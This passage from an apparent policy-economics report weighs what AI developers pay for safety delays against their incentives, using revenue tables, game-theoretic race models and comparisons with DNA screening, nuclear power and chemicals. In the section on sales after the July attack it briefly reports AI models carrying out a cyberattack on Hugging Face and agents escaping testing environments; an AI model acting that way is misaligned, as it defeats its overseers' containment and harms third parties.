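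A developer that falls behind on the index may not lose market share, because many customers couldn't detect a 2-point difference, and one who wants a model to write software may not care which is best at mathematics. Holding a release also may not put the developer seven weeks behind permanently, because its researchers can work on the next model while engineers build the safeguard. A pause in training is more serious because it delays the next model too. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. OpenAI paused training and shelved a planned release in 2026.

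### What the delay costs in revenue

A developer that delays a model risks slower growth and the loss of existing customers to a better model, but it can keep selling the models it already has. Anthropic earns about $11 billion in seven weeks at its October run rate, and most of that would still come in during a delay.

New models seem to matter a great deal, since more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts*). But this figure overstates what a delay would cost, because many customers move from one version of Claude to the next. If the new version had been late, they would probably have kept paying for the old one for a while.

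A better estimate starts from the $10 billion rise in Anthropic's run rate in October. It assumes that the run rate would keep rising by $10 billion a month, that all of this growth depends on releasing the next model on time, and that no existing customer leaves. Under these assumptions, growth stops during the delay. When the model goes on sale, the run rate either jumps at once to where it would have been without the delay, or starts growing again from the lower level and stays behind. The table gives the revenue lost over the first year in each case.

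| Length of delay | Growth catches up at once | Growth never catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $22 million | $2.3 billion |
| 2 weeks | $89 million | $4.5 billion |
| 7 weeks | $1.1 billion | $15 billion |

If revenue eventually catches up to where it would have been without the delay, a short delay costs little, but doubling its length makes it cost about four times as much, because the shortfall is larger and lasts longer. If revenue never catches up, the company loses more than $2 billion for each week of delay, mostly after the model has gone on sale.

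The argument that a developer can catch up after a delay fits a single delay better than a standing rule. If a developer holds every new model for seven weeks, the delays don't add up, but each model still comes out seven weeks later than it otherwise would. This is true even if its researchers keep working during each hold.

The table probably overstates the lost growth, because customers are still finding uses for the current models and some growth would continue without a new one. But it leaves out the loss from customers who switch to a rival and take their existing spending with them. It also counts revenue instead of profit, though the difference may be small, because a developer that has rented its chips for years in advance saves little by serving fewer customers.

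Restricting a release costs the developer less than delaying it for everyone, because the developer can sell the model to customers it trusts while it works on a safeguard for the rest. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about 25 per cent of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If the company released a new model only to them, it could keep roughly a quarter of the sales it would otherwise postpone. DNA providers do something similar when they ship to a university they know and hold an order from a customer they don't. But the customers left out may resent a restricted release more than a full delay, because their competitors would have the better model.

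### How easily customers switch

Whether growth catches up depends on what customers do while they wait. In principle, they can switch easily. Anthropic charges most customers by usage, so these customers can spend less without breaking a long contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude and also compete with it, so a business can often buy a rival's model from the same supplier.

Figures from one platform suggest that some customers do switch quickly. Open models handled 13 per cent of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in April 2026 and more than half in August, Yeni Şafak reports. Yet Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Developers seem to have moved much of their cheap work to open models while continuing to pay for Claude where quality mattered more. Traffic isn't a count of customers, so new users or a few very large projects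 could also explain part of the change. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for compliance would find it harder to switch than Vercel's users, who write software for a living.

Anthropic's existing customers have not been leaving on any large scale. The Indian Express reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier were spending $900, even after counting those who left. This is strong evidence that customers wanted more of the product, but weaker evidence of loyalty, because they may have increased their spending on OpenAI's models just as fast.

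The third quarter of 2026 comes closest to a natural test. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, believes Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, partly because several versions of Claude Opus were unpopular and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, but the increase in dollars fell less sharply, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion.

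Anthropic still added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue with weaker models than it wanted, which suggests that customers don't desert a company as soon as it loses the lead. The slowdown could still have cost Anthropic billions, but weaker models are only one possible cause. Mowshowitz also mentions a problem with how one model's terms handled customer data, and others have blamed a seasonal dip. The run rate then jumped by $10 billion in October, which suggests that a bad quarter need not do permanent damage. A one-off delay of seven weeks is therefore likely to cost more than the $1.1 billion in the table but much less than the $15 billion.

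An unnamed source said OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched Astra. If the source is right, this also suggests that a strong new model brings in money quickly, and that a developer that holds one back gives up at least some of that money.

### Budget share or delay

One objection to the fourth premise is that safety also takes a small share of an AI developer's budget. The hypothetical testing budget came to about 1 per cent of revenue, and the new classifiers might add 0.2 per cent. If screening is cheap for a DNA company because it costs about 1 per cent of sales, then safety should count as cheap for Anthropic.

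The objection is right about testing and the newer kind of classifier, which a large AI developer can afford as easily as a large DNA provider can afford screening. It doesn't work for delay, because a budget includes what a company spends but not what it gives up. If a final round of tests costs $5 million and delays a model by a week, the tests cost less than 0.01 per cent of the run rate, but on the table's assumptions the delay costs at least $22 million and perhaps $2.3 billion.

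A fair comparison counts lost business for both DNA providers and AI developers. Screening costs a DNA provider about 0.8 per cent of sales, including lost orders, if its checks lose it one order in a thousand. If Anthropic's annualised revenue started at $81 billion and rose by $10 billion a month, the company would take in about $141 billion over the next year. A seven-week delay would cost it 0.8 per cent of that revenue if growth caught up as soon as the delay ended, and 11 per cent if growth never caught up.

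The lower figure is no worse than what DNA companies have paid for years. The higher one is closer to the cost of manually checking a $140 order from a new customer, which a specialist provider would struggle to bear on every sale. The fourth premise therefore depends largely on the claim that rivals keep the customers they win during a delay, and the evidence for that is mixed. The premise would be stronger if developers had to hold every model for months or stop training.

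Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints", Yeni Şafak reports. Lawyers put almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the statement is little evidence of how large the effect is. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that it might discover a problem only after release and have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If delaying a release prevents this, the savings offset part of the cost of the delay.

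A developer's safety budget is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would delay a release for safety. It could double its testing staff and still release every model the day it was ready. A delay would also hurt some developers less than others. Google would still have advertising revenue if Gemini were late, whereas Anthropic gets substantially all of its revenue from AI and would have to keep paying for its rented chips throughout the delay.

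## When a company will pay for safety without being made to

A simple inequality can combine the costs and motives of both industries. It is only an illustration, because real managers don't decide by formula, but it shows which facts the comparison between DNA and AI depends on. A company pays for a safety measure voluntarily when

*C* + *L* ≤ *R* + *G*

All four terms are amounts of money over the same period. Each compares the company's position with the measure to its position without it.

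- *C* is the direct cost, such as staff, software and computing power.
- *L* is the profit lost to rivals, meaning profit the company would have made from customers if it had skipped the measure.
- *R* is the expected reputational and legal loss that the measure avoids. It equals the fall in the chance of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the company, which may be far less than it would cost the public.
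- *G* is the profit from customers who choose the company, or pay it more, because it is safer.

### Both industries in the inequality

If a DNA provider has sales of $100 million a year and checking flagged orders costs 0.7 per cent of sales, *C* is $700,000. If the checks drive away one order in a thousand and the gross margin is 50 per cent, *L* is $50,000. Even if *R* were zero, the gross profit from customers who insist on screening would cover the total of $750,000 if they bought $1.5 million of DNA a year, or 1.5 per cent of the provider's sales. One drug company could buy that much.

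The seven-week delay at Anthropic would cost between $1.1 billion and $15 billion in revenue. This can be treated as lost profit, since the company would still be paying for its chips. If no customer pays extra for the delay, *R* must be at least as large as the loss. If an accident would cost the company $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that accident by at least 1.1 percentage points at the low estimate, or 15 points at the high one. If the accident would destroy the company's entire $1.5 trillion valuation, a reduction of 0.07 points or 1 point would be enough.

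A purely selfish AI developer could therefore choose to delay if its managers believed that the model had a real chance of ruining the company and that seven weeks of work would remove much of that risk. This is a weakness in the argument's fifth premise, that private reasons for caution do not cover the cost. However, managers who thought ruin very unlikely would use the same formula and decide not to delay.

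Only *C* has been estimated with any confidence, so nobody can settle this with data. For DNA companies, estimates of *L* depend on guesses about how many impatient customers leave. For Anthropic, the high estimate of *L* is about 14 times the low one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious ones, but adds that there is limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long term. *R* is even harder to estimate, because no one is known to have made a weapon from synthetic DNA and no AI accident has yet ruined a large developer.

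Evidence on *G* consists mostly of examples such as AstraZeneca, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect *G* to be small for AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells its model to competing companies, which build products on it. The developer may spend too little on safety because it isn't paid for all the value that a safer model creates. The companies that build on the model, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete for users.

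*R* also shrinks if a company might fail for other reasons. A developer that expects to run out of money within a year has little to lose from a lawsuit five years away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive despite their high valuations. It suggests compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, since insurers would then demand a minimum level of safety.

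The inequality assumes that companies care only about profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the same assumption, but as a worst case that the three writers do not find plausible. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation. Managers and employees who dislike harming people will usually accept a higher cost than the inequality allows, as Blue Heron's founders may have done.

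### When rivals pay too

If every DNA provider screens, none loses orders to a rival for doing so. *G* also falls, because customers who want a supplier that screens can choose any provider.

But *L* remains, because it includes the business a company could win by dropping the measure. Suppose all providers screen, and one order in a thousand would move to a provider that didn't. A provider with 10 per cent of the market could increase its sales by up to 0.9 per cent if it stopped screening, because its rivals together sell nine times as much as it does. A provider with 1 per cent could gain up to 9.9 per cent, because its rivals sell 99 times as much.

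These are upper limits, since some impatient customers wouldn't find the one lax supplier and others would avoid it. Still, they suggest why universal voluntary screening would be hard to maintain even though each screening company loses so little. The temptation to skip screening is greatest for small companies, which also have the least reputation to lose.

The same is true of a delay that all AI developers share. Customers would have no better model to move to, so each developer's loss would probably be nearer the low estimate than the high one. But a developer that skipped the delay would have the best model on the market for seven weeks, about as long as a typical lead lasts. How rivals would respond if one of them stopped paying for safety is therefore more important than what they do today.

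### A race between AI teams

Game theory studies choices like these, where each player's best move depends on what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of an AI race.

1. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
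3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

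A large µ means teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners on safety rarely decides who wins the race. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety.

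The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut of 0.01 would add 0.005 to a team's expected payoff and subtract 0.005 from it. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. If both teams had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disaster and twice the expected payoff. Neither team can bring about that outcome alone, because a team that stays at complete safety while its rival cuts will usually lose.

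When no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the general formula for the safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas for some simple cases.

| Case | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
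|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams (µ = 1, *e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams (µ = 1, *e* = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two less hostile teams (µ = 1, *e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in these cases. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so extra risk in its own AI seldom harms it. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

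Less hostility makes the race safer, because losing to a successful rival is then less bad than a disaster. Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to compensate, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind will cut its own precautions. With *e* = 1 and all capabilities known, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

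### When rivals can see and respond

The result about information depends on the teams choosing only once, so it isn't a general case for secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily in the background. When the better of the two models gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

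Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows as it develops its own model, and *β* the rate at which its rival's development reduces that profit. Let *g* be the speed of safety research, as a share of the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, represented here by a constant rate of disaster.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the simplest kind keeps them at the pace of safety research.
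- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint profitable.

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. The leader would gain by slowing down if its rival also slowed down after catching up.

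Pacing is easier to sustain when firms can see what their rivals are doing, because a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond. If firms can develop models secretly for a long time before releasing them, one of them can speed up and build a lasting lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this period of secrecy.

Trust matters as well as visibility. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. The paper reports that in January 2026, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

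Economists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can restrain companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI as capable as people, and finds that the players race however large the catastrophe would be. This result is easiest to understand if each company expects its rival to go ahead regardless. Holding back would then not prevent the disaster, so *R* would be close to zero and the company would consider only the prize it would lose.

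Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to compare labs acting alone with labs acting together. In the example, three labs start with a system that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab considers only about a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing goes into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller.

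In Gan's model, making every lab put 25 per cent of its computing into safety research, five times the baseline, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent. That is much less than slowing down achieves. But the 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would race as fast as they do in the scenario. The model therefore shows how the incentives work if the scenario is right, but not whether AI companies face them.

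*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, paired volunteers each chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

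The researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but unsafe choices were about as common at 60 per cent as at 90. They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. These patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment because the researchers found them after their predictions had failed. The players were also individuals in a short game, whereas a company has a board, lawyers and investors who can restrain it or push it on.

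### Conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues treat AI safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off if they all took care, but each has a reason not to. As an example with invented figures, suppose a delay costs either of two developers $1 billion directly, and a developer that delays alone loses another $4 billion to its rival. Each developer's delay also lowers both companies' expected losses from an accident by $2 billion, because an accident at either would damage both. The table shows what one developer gains or loses, in billions of dollars, compared with neither delaying.

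| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | +3 | −3 |
| Developer releases | +6 | 0 |

The developer is $3 billion better off if it releases, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both release and gain nothing, although each would have gained $3 billion if both had delayed.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

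- high trust, meaning that each company is confident the other will cooperate;
- a large shared upside, here the $3 billion from delaying together;
- low exposure, meaning a small loss for a company that delays alone;
- low advantage, meaning a small gain for a company that releases while its rival delays;
- a large shared downside if nobody cooperates.

With the figures in the table, a developer that is certain its rival will delay still does better by releasing, so trust alone gives it no reason to delay. If the two agree that a company that releases while the other delays must pay a $4 billion penalty, the gain from doing so falls from $6 billion to $2 billion. If *p* is the chance that the rival delays, a developer can then expect, in billions of dollars, 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from delaying and 2*p* from releasing. Delaying is better when *p* is above 75 per cent, so evidence that the rival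 can be trusted can now change the developer's decision.

DNA providers come closer to meeting these conditions. A large provider that screens alone risks losing perhaps one order in a thousand, and would gain little by being the one company that doesn't screen. An AI developer that delays alone could lose billions. Askell and colleagues add that a close race makes cooperation harder, and the leading AI models are usually close.

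They also ask why companies in other industries where speed is valuable, such as drug makers, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces already make those companies bear more of the cost of a failure. Since self-regulation is only one of these four, the safety of medicines is weak evidence that it would work alone.

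### Promises that rivals can punish

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties that apply only to companies that have promised to be safe. In its model, two developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower than unsafe development. If an unsafe winner suffers a disaster, it loses everything it has gained.

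When unsafe development is 50 per cent faster, the outcome in the model depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33 per cent, the players are better off taking the risk. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety on their own. In between, they would be better off if both developed safely, but unsafe development spreads because players copy whoever earns more.

Before the race, the players can agree to develop safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher somewhat. A player that openly refuses to agree faces no penalty, but it gains little, because the players who would have kept an agreement with it then develop unsafely too.

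This arrangement increases safety in the middle zone without punishing risk-taking where the risk is low. It works best when punishing a cheat slows the punisher only a little. If the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the cheat loses 1, cheating is not a serious problem. If both lose 1, some players keep making promises and breaking them. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

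*To regulate or not* (2019) states that, in this line of work, the risk falls only on the player who takes it. This assumption is one weakness of the model as a guide to frontier AI. It is why a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as acceptable in the model. If the disaster were a pandemic, most of the victims would have had no part in the race.

It is also unclear how one AI developer could punish another. A developer can't slow a rival's research, and rivals that agreed to penalise each other for releasing products early might break competition law. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts. A consortium of DNA companies can mildly punish a company that doesn't screen by refusing to admit it, but exclusion hurts the company only if customers care about membership.

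### Which assumptions fit

The table compares the main assumptions of the race models with the two industries.

| Assumption | Frontier AI | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety slows the company down | True of delays and pauses in training, less so of testing | True only of flagged orders |
| The first to finish takes most of the prize | Not so far, but possible later | False |
| A disaster ruins every company | Possible if people lose control of AI, unlikely for smaller accidents | Partly, through shared reputation and new laws |
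| Companies choose their level of safety once | False | False |

A DNA synthesis provider that ships a gene a day early wins that order, but it doesn't win the whole market, and its rival can compete for the next order on equal terms. Race models therefore explain little about why DNA companies screened. The ordinary inequality, with a small *L*, explains it better.

The assumption that there is a single prize is also the most doubtful one for AI. The lead changes hands often, and Anthropic kept growing while its models were behind. This looks more like what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but nobody ever wins for good. They note that such a race still rewards speed when the leaders are close, but that being first isn't always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research. A single prize would become more realistic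 if a company built a system that could improve its successors much faster than human researchers can. Managers' beliefs about the prize matter more than whether it exists, because a company that expects a final prize will race for it.

The assumption about disaster matters nearly as much. *Racing to the Precipice* gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so the disaster affects all of them equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. But if an AI model helped a criminal shut down a hospital, its developer would suffer most and its rivals might gain customers. *R* would then be larger for that developer than a model with equal losses implies. Competition can therefore encourage caution as well as speed when accidents are moderate.

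### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Two older industries provide a test of the theory. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. The companies had to spend heavily on training, staff and maintenance to meet its standards.

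Every term in the inequality favoured paying for safety. The accident had shown that a failure at one plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so *R* was large and widely shared. Most operators were then utilities with a local monopoly and prices set by state regulators. Households couldn't switch to a less careful nuclear operator, so *L* was close to zero. A utility could also ask its regulator to let it recover much of *C* from customers.

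INPO could also rely on the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can order a plant to shut down. Askell and colleagues report that INPO is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's scheme. They suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with the commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety was due to INPO. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules in the same period.

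A later change in the industry allows a better test of whether competition undermines safety. About half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. A 2014 study by Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes at the others. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and improved on some measures. This suggests that competition need not erode safety standards once inspectors and a regulator are in place. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for repairs, so its owner profits from preventing faults, whereas an AI developer that holds back a model for safety gives up sales.

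### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, whose members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance. Like the nuclear operators, the companies shared a damaged reputation, but they competed for customers and no regulator enforced their promises.

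In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' progress with that of chemical companies outside the programme, using the toxic emissions figures that US factories must report to the government. Members did not improve faster, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

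The study can't prove that joining made companies worse, because companies chose whether to join, and members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their progress. Members might, for example, have already made the easiest reductions and had less room to improve. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared reputation and a public promise are enough.

### What INPO had

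The IGSC and INPO are both groups of competent companies that share a standard, but INPO had four things that the IGSC lacks. Every company in the industry was a member, INPO's inspectors visited repeatedly, a regulator could close a plant that ignored those inspectors, and members could not easily take each other's customers. The IGSC does not require a retest after a company joins, and its members compete on price with each other and with companies outside the consortium.

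On this comparison the IGSC looks more like Responsible Care, but its large members seem to have screened orders anyway. The most likely reason is that screening costs little, and weak enforcement does less damage when a company saves little by cheating. A chemical company that wants to cut its emissions may have to rebuild part of a factory, whereas a DNA provider has to pay someone to review one order in a hundred.

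AI developers have neither the low cost nor the enforcement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. Outside audits would go further than Responsible Care did in the years that King and Lenox studied, but an auditor who finds a serious fault can't close a company the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. The company's customers can also switch to another developer while it fixes the fault.

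## Reputation, liability and customers as reasons for caution in AI

Without a regulator to enforce its safety promises, an AI developer needs its own reasons to keep them. The inequality has two terms for these reasons, *R* (the reputational and legal loss a safety measure avoids) and *G* (the profit from customers who prefer a safer company). The argument's fifth premise is that they are too small to cover the cost of delaying or weakening a model. The accidents, lawsuits and share sale of 2026 provide some evidence about both.

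### Sales after the July attack

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). If customers punish developers for accidents, OpenAI should have lost sales after this one.

The best public figures come from Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses, and reports what share of its customers pay each AI developer. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* shows that 39.5 per cent paid OpenAI and 42.4 per cent paid Anthropic before the disclosure. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* puts the September shares at 40.6 and 43.8 per cent. OpenAI's share was still about 39.5 per cent in August, so it rose by roughly one percentage point in the second month after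 the attack became public.

These figures rule out a mass departure, but they could hide a smaller loss. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, linked OpenAI's growth that summer to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that developers liked. Without the attack, OpenAI might have grown faster. Anthropic is a poor comparison because its AI agents had also escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. Ramp also counts companies rather than money, so its figures would barely change if a few large customers left. Its data show that 1 per cent of customers provide 80 per cent of business revenue at both developers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*.

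Even a small loss of customers could be expensive. If the attack kept OpenAI's share one percentage point lower than it would have been, the company lost about 2.5 per cent of its business customers. If its other customers left at the same rate, OpenAI would lose about $1.3 billion a year, based on its unconfirmed $50 billion run rate. This is slightly more than the low estimate for a seven-week delay at Anthropic. But OpenAI's managers would find it hard to separate such a loss from the effects of new models and price cuts, so it might not influence their next decision.

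Investors do not seem to have been put off by the incidents either. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Strong demand let it increase the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, although US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors might have paid even more for a company with no accidents, but the incidents did not stop Anthropic from raising money.

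### Who pays for one developer's accident

An AI developer can benefit from a rival's accident if the rival's customers switch to it. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as minimal. But an accident can also turn politicians, courts and the public against the whole industry. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any developer could lead to "broad reputational damage to the AI industry".

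The lawsuits show both effects. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more capable models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's accident is now part of a case against four of its rivals. But the eight US states that sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users named only OpenAI.

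A developer seems to bear most of the legal costs when it harms its own users, but when people fear that AI is out of control, its rivals share the damage. Sharing the damage weakens each developer's incentive to be cautious, as it does for DNA providers, but probably by less, because there are only a few large AI developers and each would bear a substantial part of any backlash.

### Lawsuits over everyday harm

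Everyday harm here means an injury to particular people for which a court can award damages, such as a death after a chatbot encouraged suicide. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits. Florida sued it in June, British Columbia sued in September, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate cases on 14 October, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users and keeps improving them.

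Liability could cost AI developers large sums. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Newsroom America reports that the states' legal strategy won only $942 million from Meta, presumably because it counts fewer claims. The two figures span roughly the same range as the $1.1 billion to $15 billion that a seven-week delay might cost Anthropic. Liability for everyday harm can therefore be as expensive as delaying a product, which was hardly imaginable for a DNA provider.

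However, a developer can reduce this liability without delaying its most capable model. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stricter limits on conversations about suicide. A developer worried about lawsuits from parents has good reason to build such features but little reason to spend seven weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a virus.

In September Florida, one of the plaintiffs, asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, a case about teenagers could delay OpenAI for longer than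 it would choose to wait.

### Catastrophes and insurance

A company's assets again limit its liability for a disaster that kills thousands of people, but AI developers have far more assets to lose. In the earlier example, a DNA provider saved only $450 a year by making a $10 billion disaster much less likely. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay the full $10 billion. If victims had the same one in four chance of winning in court, the same reduction in risk would be worth $225,000 a year to the company.

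The incentive is 500 times as strong, but it is still far smaller than the cost of delay. A one-week delay would cost Anthropic at least $22 million in revenue. For liability alone to justify it, the delay would have to lower the chance of the disaster by about 0.9 percentage points. At the high estimate of $2.3 billion, it would have to lower the chance by 92 percentage points. If the disaster cost $10 trillion, Anthropic couldn't pay for most of it.

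California has made it somewhat easier for victims to win. According to Athrappully, state law bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove that the model caused their injury and that the developer was at fault.

The nonprofits are trying to avoid the limit on assets by suing for an injunction before any disaster, since a court order can prevent harm that no company could pay for afterwards. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which may be a weak basis because private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property themselves. That is difficult when the disaster hasn't happened.

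Insurance could give developers a more regular reason for caution, because an insurer turns a rare loss into a yearly premium and can charge careful customers less. But Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If nobody sells the cover, developers won't face a premium that rises with the danger of their models.

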